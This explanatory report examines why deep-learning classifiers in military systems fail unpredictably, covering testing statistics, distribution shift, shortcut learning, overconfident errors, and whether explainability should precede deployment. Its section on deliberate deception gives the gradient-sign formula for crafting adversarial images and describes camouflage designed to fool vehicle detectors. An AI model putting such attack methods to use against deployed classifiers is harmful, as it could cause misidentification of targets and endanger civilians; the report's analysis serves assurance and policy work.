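# Unpredictable and Opaque Failures in Military AI, and Whether Explainability Should Be Required Before Deployment

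## What do opacity, predictability and assurance mean for a weapon?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgement, such as searching surveillance video, steering drones or picking out targets. Much of the newer software relies on deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, so no programmer has to write out the steps. Deep learning appeals to militaries in large part because it does well with images. But the engineers who build a deep-learning system often cannot predict which inputs it will get wrong or explain its mistakes afterwards. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists both problems among the risks of military AI, citing data problems that may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes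 and the "black box" nature of the systems.

Some people hold that no military should deploy such a system until someone can explain its behaviour. Others think that testing, limits on use and well-trained operators are enough. People in this debate do not always mean the same thing by the same word. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on transparency and military AI, groups explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability under the heading of transparency. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) describes "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. An example helps to distinguish the terms.

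### A drone that sorts vehicles

Suppose a small armed drone patrols a stretch of road with a camera. An onboard neural network, the kind of program that deep learning produces, labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian. The drone is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary.

A picture reaches the network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 numbers. The network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and a constant. It passes the sum to the next layer, or passes on zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with what it receives. The network finally outputs two scores that add up to one, such as 0.94 for "military" and 0.06 for "civilian".

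Before training, the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Engineers then gather many thousands of pictures of vehicles, and people label each one. A training program runs a picture through the network and computes the loss, L, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct label. With some calculus the program works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

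w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over all the pictures many times until the network also does well on labelled pictures that the engineers kept aside. The engineers then usually freeze the weights and install the network.

The engineers chose the pictures, the labels, the number of layers and the formula for the loss, but nobody wrote a rule that a vehicle with a turret is military. Training set the weights, of which there are commonly millions, through a long run of small corrections. A single weight does not usually stand for turrets or anything else that people have a name for, and it affects how the system handles a great many pictures. An engineer can therefore print out every weight and still not know why a bread van scored 0.94. Opacity means that people know the system's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. It is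 different from secrecy, because the manufacturer's own staff do not know either.

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says that training data partly expresses the requirements for a system because it creates an "approximate mapping" between inputs and outputs. The drone's working specification of "military vehicle" is therefore, to a large extent, its training photographs, including any pattern in them that nobody noticed.

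### Autonomous weapons, decision support and simple rules

The same network could be used in two different products. If its label can trigger an attack directly, the drone is an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If the label goes to a screen, where an operator sees a box around a truck and decides what to do, the network is part of a decision-support system. The calculation is the same in both products, and equally opaque. A software change may be all that separates them. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that today's remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous with just an upgrade.

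Autonomy does not require a neural network. Most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC described in 2019 ran on simple rules. An air-defence system, for example, fires when its sensors detect an object within a certain speed range and on a certain trajectory. A 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator.

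Some years later, a survey of loitering munitions, which are expendable aircraft that hover over an area and then crash into a target, had a similar result. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models and found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. The survey relied on open sources, so the true number may have been higher even then.

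Policymakers have been slow to adopt the distinction. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing treaties and principles for not distinguishing between conventional autonomous weapons and those built on modern AI. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, separate autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best way of achieving them. An air-defence gun can have considerable autonomy even though its programmers fully understand it, while software that only proposes targets may be opaque to everyone despite having no autonomy over the use of force.

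### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs its task without failing under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what it will do in particular circumstances. The ICRC insists on this distinction and also separates two senses of predictability. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if people know how it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if they know the outcome of activating it.

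The anti-personnel landmine is the plainest illustration of unpredictability in the broad sense. A mine may go off every time something of a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable, and its mechanism is well known, which makes it predictable in the narrow sense. Yet whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. Similarly, the user of a loitering munition that homes in on one type of radar signal knows the trigger but not which radar will set it off, where, or whether civilians will be nearby. According to the ICRC, all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in this broad sense, because the environment triggers them. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, because the process is also obscure.

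Some invented figures for the drone show how a reliable system can still fail in a way that nobody predicted. Suppose its network labels 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, a score of 98 per cent that might satisfy a buyer. Suppose too that 150 of the 200 errors fall on just 300 pictures of civilian trucks carrying long pipes. The network then mislabels half of those pictures and about one in 200 of the rest. If the drone is sent to a valley where a pipeline is being built and every third vehicle is such a truck, it will mislabel roughly one vehicle in six. The 98 per cent was true of the mix of vehicles in the test, and unless someone had sorted the errors by cargo, nobody would have had reason to expect trouble in the valley. People can be quite sure that a system will fail without knowing which failures will occur. In a statement that UNIDIR released with one of his studies, the researcher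 Arthur Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, divides predictability somewhat differently. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns how far people can anticipate what it will do on a given mission. The predictability of effects concerns how far they can anticipate the consequences of using it. His example is a drone that flies autonomously into a tunnel or cave. It may have performed faultlessly in every trial, but the people who send it in do not know what is inside, so they cannot know what it will do there. For the vehicle-sorting drone, technical predictability concerns whether the 98 per cent holds in a new region. Operational predictability concerns which vehicles it will pick out this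 afternoon, and the effects also depend on who is standing beside them. The ICRC's broad sense roughly covers operational predictability and the predictability of effects. Its narrow sense, knowledge of the process, has no exact counterpart in Holland Michel's scheme, because a system can perform as it did in testing while its workings remain obscure.

In the tunnel case, users may know how the drone would respond to anything it meets, but they don't know what is in the tunnel. With learned systems, users often don't know how the system will respond either. Bode and Watts quote Holland Michel, who writes that this may be hard to anticipate because the system may pursue its goals in ways "not necessarily logical or reasonable by human standards".

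To see the difference, imagine that a commander somehow obtains photographs of every vehicle that will use the road tomorrow. With a list like that for radars, the user of an anti-radar munition could say which ones would set it off. The commander with the photographs still could not say how the drone would label the vehicles, except by running the photographs through the network and looking, and even then the light or the camera angle on the day might produce a different label. None of this comes from chance. Once the weights are fixed, the same picture should give the same scores every time. There is simply no shorter route to the answer than doing the calculation. (Some systems go on learning after deployment, and then even yesterday's answer is no sure guide. The ICRC reports that most civilian developers avoid this because it leads to more errors.)

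Limits on use therefore reduce uncertainty about what the drone will encounter more than uncertainty about how its network will respond. The ICRC recommends limits on task, area and time. If the drone may fly only over one road for two hours, for example, it will encounter less. Such limits reduce uncertainty about the network's responses only to the extent that they keep the drone among scenes like those in its tests. Spazian and colleagues point out that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it also varies with the surroundings and with what the operators can understand.

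### Explanations and records

Explainability is the degree to which people can give the reasons for a system's output in terms that a particular person can use. The full list of weights is in a sense a complete account of why the bread van scored 0.94, but a pilot cannot use it. Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes a growing body of research on "explainable AI", which aims to make artificial systems understandable to the people who have a stake in them. What counts as understandable differs between an engineer, an operator and a judge.

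One way to get explainability is to build an interpretable model, whose workings people can read directly without a second method to explain them. The drone might use a short checklist of whether the vehicle has tracks, has a turret and is longer than seven metres, which anyone could follow. The ICRC makes a related distinction between machine-learning techniques that store what they have learned in an organised structure, which a user can interrogate (with difficulty, if it is large), and neural networks, which have no such structure. To use the checklist, though, the drone would have to work out from 150,528 numbers whether the picture shows a turret, and engineers would most likely use a neural network for that, so the readable checklist would depend on an opaque model.

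The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for an opaque model after training. A common form is a coloured map laid over the picture to mark the pixels that contributed most to the score. Fidelity is how closely the map matches what the network computed, and a map with low fidelity can still look convincing.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and what it did. If the drone's makers kept good records, an investigator could establish which version of the network the drone was running, which pictures it was trained on, who labelled them, and that it gave a certain van a score of 0.94 at 10:42. Those records might be enough to find a mislabelled batch of photographs or an operator who ignored a restriction, but they would not explain why the network gave the van that score.

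### Assurance

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Dstl stresses that assurance does not guarantee this. It typically produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Some of the evidence concerns how the developers built the system, and some comes from testing the finished system. Dstl wants the case to include attempts to make the system misbehave, and says that people who find no negative evidence probably have not looked hard enough.

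Assurance for the drone would begin with testing. Dstl defines a test as a check of one specific function against a pass mark, and an evaluation as an overall judgement that combines many tests with experimental use. Verification checks the system against its specification, while validation checks it against what the user needs. A network that recognises 95 per cent of tanks, as its contract demanded, passes verification but fails validation if the soldiers need it to tell army lorries from civilian ones. Dstl also warns that the drone's onboard computer may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained the network, so testers should use the drone's own hardware where they can. The ICRC notes that testers cannot try all possible inputs, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered.

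The weapons review comes next. Before a state adopts a new weapon, it checks that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to carry out this review. The reviewing lawyers depend heavily on the testers, since they can hardly judge whether forces can direct the drone at military vehicles alone without knowing how often, and on what, it goes wrong. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that, under the US directive on autonomous weapons then in force, officials could obtain a waiver of the testing requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not of the legal review. A lawyer reviewing a learned system under such a waiver could have had very little to go on. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, from an advocacy group also called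 Article 36, proposes giving reviewers more to examine through a legal requirement of "explicability", which would rule out some kinds of system altogether.

If the drone passes, a senior official or commander decides whether to approve it and sets its operating envelope, which is the set of places, times, targets and conditions in which forces may use it. For example, they might be allowed to use it only against armoured vehicles on a particular road, by day, when there is no snow on the ground.

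Even if the drone itself doesn't change, the risk grows with the number of drones in use and the time they spend in operation, which Dstl calls exposure. At an error rate of 2 per cent, one drone that labels 500 vehicles a day makes ten mistakes a day, and a thousand such drones make 10,000. Dstl adds that autonomous systems will meet situations that nobody anticipated, so assurance may need to continue while they are in use. For the drone, this would mean logging its labels, comparing them with what was really on the road, and withdrawing it if the labels become less accurate. If the engineers then retrain the network on new pictures, its weights change and testing has to start again.

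## Why are a deep-learning weapon's failures hard to predict?

Armies developed their methods for testing weapons long before weapons contained neural networks. These methods work well for something like an artillery shell but less well for the vehicle-sorting drone, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of how networks learn.

### How engineers test a shell

A shell can fail in a limited number of ways, and its makers know most of them. The fuze, which sets off the explosive, may not arm. Damp may have got into the propellant, or a battery may have gone flat in storage. These faults have physical causes, so engineers know to check for the effects of heat, cold, damp, rough handling and age, and they can bake, freeze and shake shells before firing them. If shells work at −40 and +50 degrees, engineers have good physical reasons to expect them to work at 20.

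To find out how often shells fail, engineers fire a random sample from each batch. Suppose they fire n shells and every one works. The true failure rate may still not be zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be. If each shell fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n work is (1 − p)^n. The engineers then look for the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

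(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most about 1 per cent, and after 30,000, at most about 0.01 per cent.

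The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the weapon is used in conditions like those of the test. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for shells. A flat battery in one shell does not affect the battery in the next, and being fired from a howitzer affects a shell in much the same way on a test range as in a war. When a shell fails, the loss is mostly that one shell, and the gunners can fire another.

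Testers can easily run the drone's network on 30,000 pictures, because pictures cost far less than shells, but those pictures may not be independent trials. Twenty minutes of video at 25 frames a second yields 30,000 pictures, and if they all show the same 40 vehicles on the same afternoon, the test is closer to 40 trials than to 30,000. Engineers also tend to retrain a network after each disappointing test and then test it again. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that this can fit a weapon too closely to its test site. A weapon trained on pictures of many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may then do worse in the tropics. The US Air Force has decades of experience in testing aircraft and missiles, but its procedures do not carry over directly to AI, according to a 2023 study for the service by the National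 Academies, which advise the American government on science.

### Smoke and other changes of scene

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data it meets in use. Suppose the drone mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 40 per cent in smoke. If 5 per cent of the test pictures contain smoke, its overall error rate in the test is

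0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

or about 3 per cent. In a battle where half the pictures contain smoke, it is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%

The drone makes seven times as many mistakes, although nothing about the drone has changed.

If the testers had recorded their results for smoke separately, anyone could redo this calculation for any mixture of smoke and clear air. But they would have had to suspect that smoke mattered and test enough smoky scenes. If 5 per cent of the pictures in a 300-picture test show smoke, that is only 15 pictures. Even if the network labelled all 15 correctly, the rule of three would support only the claim that it errs in fewer than about 20 per cent of smoky scenes.

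Several teams have measured how large such effects can be. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from the US Military Academy and the Department of Defense, tested object detectors on simulated drone pictures of a city. The team trained one detector on 1,000 pictures without weather effects, and five others on pictures dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of its detections that are right) with recall (the share of the objects present that it finds). The fair-weather detector scored 0.68 on new fair-weather pictures, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets of pictures with mixed weather. The detectors trained on bad weather did better, scoring between 0.48 and 0.57 on two of the mixed sets, but only about 0.32 on the hardest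 one. The weather was simulated, so the drops may differ in size on real drones.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on real footage. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, several defence companies and other institutes, had recorded the 3,316 frames at a French military site and a Norwegian testing facility. The footage had never been public, so none of the detectors could have learned from it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a bus. The best one scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, which depends on finding objects and drawing a box around them in the right place. For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 on a stricter version of the score. That version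 is harsh, since a detector can lose marks for leaving a tank's barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to a soldier. Nobody proposed fielding these detectors as they were, and Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need military pictures to train a military detector.

Retraining a network on military pictures can make it more accurate on clean pictures but less accurate when the vehicles are partly hidden. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested a general-purpose network that had learned to match pictures with captions from the internet. It identified 55.6 per cent of clean pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. After the researchers retrained its final layer on 16 pictures of each type, it identified 84 per cent. When they covered 30 per cent of each picture with simulated snow,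 the retrained network scored 43.1 per cent and the original 49.1. An army that compared the two on clean pictures would therefore have chosen the one that did worse in snow. A version with every layer retrained scored 93.3 per cent on clean pictures and did at least about as well as the original at every level of snow, though the team ran each evaluation only once.

*SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, also found that detectors ranked differently at familiar and unfamiliar sites. Larger models were not consistently more robust at unfamiliar sites, whereas van Woerden and colleagues found that larger models performed better with obstructions. Size seems to help with some changes of scene and not others, so a buyer can't assume that a larger model will be more robust.

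A simple measurement, such as how thick the haze is, may not be enough to predict the drone's performance. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a preprint by two authors at an American high school, tested detectors that help drones search for missing people. It used an optical model to add smoke or dust to ordinary daylight pictures. At the heaviest setting, smoke and dust left almost the same contrast in the picture, but one detector found 39 per cent of the people in smoke and 6 per cent in dust. The study is small and the haze is artificial, although the code is public, so others can check the result. If it holds up, a detector's performance in smoke is a poor guide to its performance in dust. Engineers know that temperature affects a shell, and roughly how, but nobody has an equivalent list of the conditions that matter for a neural network.

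### Shortcut learning

Some of these failures happen because a network has learned to recognise something other than its target. Training rewards only correct labels. If every military vehicle in the training pictures stands on churned-up mud and every civilian vehicle on tarmac, the network can label them correctly by detecting mud. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is the standard account of it. Testing may not reveal the shortcut, because engineers usually take their test pictures from the same collection as their training pictures. The same pattern then appears in both, so detecting mud raises the test score as well.

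The best-documented military case involves MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency released in the late 1990s. Researchers have used it ever since to develop software that identifies vehicles. Each image shows a vehicle and clutter, the radar echo of the surrounding ground. The clutter differed between vehicle types, and each type had matching clutter in the training and test images.

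*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews later findings. One team trained a network on only the background clutter in the images, and it still identified the right type of vehicle more than 40 per cent of the time. Researchers generally use ten types of vehicle, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. Another team tested a network that scored 98 per cent on unaltered images. Its score fell to 33 per cent when the team removed the clutter from the test images and to 27 per cent when the team hid the vehicles instead, so removing the background lowered the score almost as much as hiding the vehicle.

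Images without clutter look unlike anything in the training set, and some of the fall to 33 per cent may have happened for that reason alone. In another experiment, researchers largely avoided this problem by replacing the clutter with clutter from elsewhere, so that the images still looked normal. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. The networks had evidently learned something about the vehicles, but a large part of their original accuracy depended on the ground around them. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes what such networks learn as "incorrect but valid for biased datasets".

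An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the background can test for that shortcut by removing or swapping the background, as these teams did. Explanation methods sometimes expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. But a photograph contains many other patterns, such as the camera's characteristics, the season or the direction of the light, and any of them could happen to correlate with the labels.

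### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A careful human observer who has never seen a certain vehicle can say so. The drone's network has no such answer available. Its last layer produces two numbers, a for "military" and b for "civilian", and a standard formula turns them into scores that add up to one:

score for "military" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a exceeds b by 2.2, the score is 0.90. A picture of a cow, a shed or an unfamiliar tractor also produces an a and a b, and these can be far enough apart to give a high score. Engineers can treat 0.90 as a success rate only after checking that about 90 per cent of the labels with that score are correct, and the check holds only for pictures like those they used.

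Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) illustrate the problem with a curve in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. In their example, a program draws a smooth line through 11 points on a graph. Where the points are close together, the line can't vary much and will be about right. Where there is a wide gap, a flexible line can swing far up or down. The program still draws a line through the gap, and nothing marks that part of the line as less reliable. A neural network is a very flexible curve in a space with thousands of dimensions, where most possible pictures lie in a gap.

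The US Air Force provided a well-known example in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, about a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Testers began with a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then switched the program to a second sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Its confidence in its answers, however, was 90 per cent.

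The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, though people sometimes retell it as the accuracy the Air Force believed the program had. The 25 per cent was the accuracy Simpson described in a test, though Military Times later called it accuracy "in real conditions". His account gives no number of trials, and the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. The figures come from a general's recollection of an experimental program from five years ago, and they are weak evidence about current systems. The test matters because it combined low accuracy with high confidence. If the drone's designers allowed it to act only on scores above 0.85, the rule would block uncertain labels but let through errors like those in Simpson's test.

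More recent Air Force trials have included planning. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an exercise in which AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. Staff have to check each plan to find the bad ones, which uses up some of the time the tools save.

Engineers can catch some confident errors. Ngu and colleagues added a second program that learned rules for rejecting suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian and a vehicle in the same place. On one of the mixed-weather sets, this raised the fair-weather detector's precision from 0.35 to 0.62, while recall fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. The rules could discard false detections, but they could not find the roughly three-quarters of objects the detector had missed. Stadelmann and colleagues list other ways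 to estimate a model's uncertainty, including running several models and comparing their answers. They consider these methods useful but resource-intensive, often absent from commercial products, and unable to remove the underlying problem.

Missed objects are especially hard to notice. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator can see when a detector puts a box in the wrong place, but an image with no boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed. If the detector is supposed to warn of civilians near a target, the operator can't tell from such an image whether no civilians are there or the detector missed them.

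### Deliberate deception

The failures described so far happen by accident, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. The statistics of testing then no longer apply, because the rule of three assumes that failures turn up at random. If a network fails on one picture in 10,000 and an enemy works out which one, the enemy can present that picture every time.

The mathematics of finding it resembles the mathematics of training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker with a copy of the network can leave the weights alone, work out how each pixel value affects the loss, and move the pixels to make the loss larger:

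x ← x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the list of 150,528 numbers that make up the picture, and ε is a change too small for a person to notice. "Sign" means that each number goes up or down by ε, whichever increases the classifier's error. Changing one number by ε would barely affect the score, but all 150,528 changes push it the same way, and together they can make the classifier label a tank as a bus while the picture looks the same to a person.

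An enemy on the battlefield has to disguise the vehicle itself because he can't edit the drone's pictures. This is considerably harder, since the disguise has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method for designing camouflage to defeat vehicle detectors while blending in with the surroundings. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone might also be able to extract its network and test disguises on it at leisure.

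Traditional camouflage may be enough to make a detector fail. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on photographs of real vehicles under branches, netting or specialised military covers. The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

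The team then used an image generator to paint artificial camouflage onto some of the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6. Training against an expected disguise therefore recovers part of the loss, but it can also make detection worse. For multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised cover that the image generators drew badly, training on one generator's pictures lowered the average score from 75.4 to 66.5. The researchers tested a single detector on only 69 pictures of that kind, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

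Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported the Pentagon's concern that an enemy could make AI programs detect targets that do not exist or ignore ones that do. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, recommends that testers attack the AI component itself as well as carry out ordinary cybersecurity tests. If these attacks fail to fool a network, testers learn only that it resists the tricks they tried.

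### One network in a thousand drones

If 1 per cent of shells are duds, a thousand shells will include about ten duds and almost never more than 25. The duds are scattered among the working shells, and commanders can allow for them by firing a few extra.

Suppose a thousand drones carry identical copies of a network that mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles. If the drones look at a thousand unrelated vehicles, they will make about ten mistakes. But if an aid agency brings in a hundred trucks of a type that the network mistakes for a missile launcher, every drone that sees one is likely to make the same error. The average error rate over a year might still be 1 per cent, with most of the errors falling in one week and on one group of people.

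A second drone is also less useful as a check on the first when both run the same network. If two shells each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 per cent. If two drones with the same network each have a 1 per cent chance of mislabelling a truck, and they view it from almost the same angle, the chance that both mislabel it stays close to 1 per cent. A different angle or different light would lower that chance somewhat.

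Stadelmann and colleagues describe a program for inspecting manufactured items that classified about 95 per cent of pictures correctly, but inspecting one large item could take 30 pictures. They calculate the chance of at least one error per item as 1 − 0.95^30, or about 78.5 per cent, which assumes that errors are independent. With the same accuracy, the program could instead get every picture of certain items wrong and every picture of the rest right, in which case only 5 per cent of items would be affected.

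Armies could give different drones different networks, but these may still fail under the same conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors with quite different designs, and none detected anyone when the images were darkened to the level of a dim dusk. Liezenga and colleagues compared eight families of detectors, which all struggled with small objects seen from the air. Almost all had been trained on the same public collection of photographs. The shared photographs may not be the cause, since small objects are hard for any detector, but training on the same data is an obvious way for separate products to acquire the same weakness.

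An advantage of a shared network is that once engineers have found and corrected a fault, they can send the correction to every drone at once, whereas correcting a fault in a batch of shells requires collecting them. Connecting the drones to each other and to other systems can cause further kinds of failure, even when each network works as intended.

### Learning after fielding

A network with frozen weights can become less accurate while it sits in a warehouse, because the world changes. For example, the enemy may buy new vehicles, or civilians may start driving old army trucks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists this kind of drift among the risks of AI weapons and warns that operators may be unable to detect it.

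Letting the drone keep learning in the field is one possible answer, but its earlier tests would no longer apply once its weights changed, just as after any retraining. If each drone learned separately, a thousand drones would gradually become a thousand different networks, which would make identical errors less common but leave too many networks to test. The drone would also need someone to supply the correct labels, because learning from its own could reinforce its mistakes.

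Ordinary retraining can improve a model's performance on some data and worsen it on other data. When Liezenga and colleagues trained a detector further on civilian drone footage, its score on military footage from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on military footage from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. The researchers noticed the fall because they repeated both tests. If a weapon adjusted itself between missions, a similar fall could go unnoticed until the weapon made a mistake.

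For now this is mostly a concern about future systems. Stadelmann and colleagues write that they know of no deployed machine-learning system that learns continually, but they propose a version for soldiers that they describe as speculative. Each small team would train with its own AI assistant, and developers would use recordings of the exercises to adapt the assistant to that team. The soldiers would learn in which situations it was reliable. This might make the assistant more predictable to its own team but less predictable to anyone who had tested a different team's copy.

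### Are the errors senseless?

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that AI errors, though they often look stupid to people, are to be expected once one understands how the models work. A model gives the answer that is most likely based on its training data, and it has no separate store of facts or common sense to check that answer against.

One example is a language model's mistake on an altered riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the boy, saying, "He is my son." Many people fail to realize that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Someone gave a model a version that states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, then asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother. A person who reads the question carefully can hardly get it wrong. But the training data contained many copies of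 the original riddle, in which "mother" is right, so the wrong answer was also the statistically likely one.

Stadelmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to targeting. Suppose a system ranks a site as a probable enemy depot because it resembles depots from an earlier war. If civilians now use such sites to distribute supplies, the system will misidentify the site with high confidence. An operator who understands that the system matches old patterns and knows what has changed locally would think to check. They therefore want everyone involved to learn the basics of machine learning.

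People who know how a network was trained can often name the kinds of situation in which it is likely to fail. Specialists warned that scores on the MSTAR images might not carry over to real conditions, because the training and test images had the same background clutter. In the Air Force case, Simpson blamed the failure on the wrong training data, and anyone familiar with the field could have guessed that a program trained on oblique views would do badly on overhead ones.

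A general understanding of neural networks usually isn't enough to predict how badly a system will fail, or on which pictures. Someone who knew that the missile program would do worse from a new angle still could not have predicted whether its accuracy would be 25 per cent or 70. Nor does such an understanding explain why dust should be so much worse than smoke. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that developers find it hard to tell in advance how accurate a model will be, so they measure it on test data and assume that later data will be similar. Predicting the surgeon error also requires knowing that the riddle was in the training data, and a soldier with a targeting system will rarely know what pictures its makers used. Still, a rough idea of where a system is weak helps testers decide what to try and commanders decide where not to use it.

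### Surprises from conventional weapons

Older weapons are less predictable than the example of the shell suggests. Early in the Second World War, American submarines carried a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran deeper than its setting and often failed to explode when it hit a ship. The faults were in the design, so they affected torpedoes throughout the fleet. The Mark 14 ran too deep partly because the Navy had tested it with a lighter warhead than it carried in the war. A mechanical weapon thus suffered both a distribution shift and an error shared across the fleet. Enemies have also long used flares and decoys against missiles with fairly simple guidance.

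Even a weapon that works perfectly, such as a landmine or a radar-seeking munition, may hit the wrong people. People also make mistakes in choosing targets. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. Soldiers also see badly in smoke, so an army would need to know how often its own troops mislabel vehicles under the same conditions before deciding whether the drone's 20.5 per cent error rate is unacceptable.

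## What changes when many systems are connected?

So far the vehicle-sorting drone has worked alone or alongside copies of itself, but an army would more likely connect it to other machines. In a simplified targeting network, the drone's camera films a road, and its classifier (the neural network that labels vehicles) sends out a label, score, location and time for each vehicle. A data-fusion program compares these reports with others, such as radar tracks and intercepted radio signals, to identify which ones refer to the same vehicle. Another program ranks the vehicles on a target list. An officer then assigns a weapon, perhaps a loitering munition, which receives coordinates and a description of what to look for.

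AI may do several of these jobs. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) distinguish low-level work such as spotting enemy vehicles in a picture, medium-level work such as finding patterns in enemy movements, and high-level analysis that offers likely scenarios and perhaps recommends what to do. Reports tend to get shorter as they move up, so the officer may read "missile launcher, three sources" on the list without seeing that the original picture shows the bread van.

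### Maier's two criteria

Engineers call some networks of this kind a system of systems, meaning a set of independently run systems connected to do what none of them does alone. People use the phrase loosely, and it could describe even a laptop, which is made of smaller systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two criteria to narrow it. The first, operational independence, means that each component could still do something useful if the network were taken apart. The second, managerial independence, means that the components are in fact run separately, by different organisations that buy them and operate them at least partly for their own purposes.

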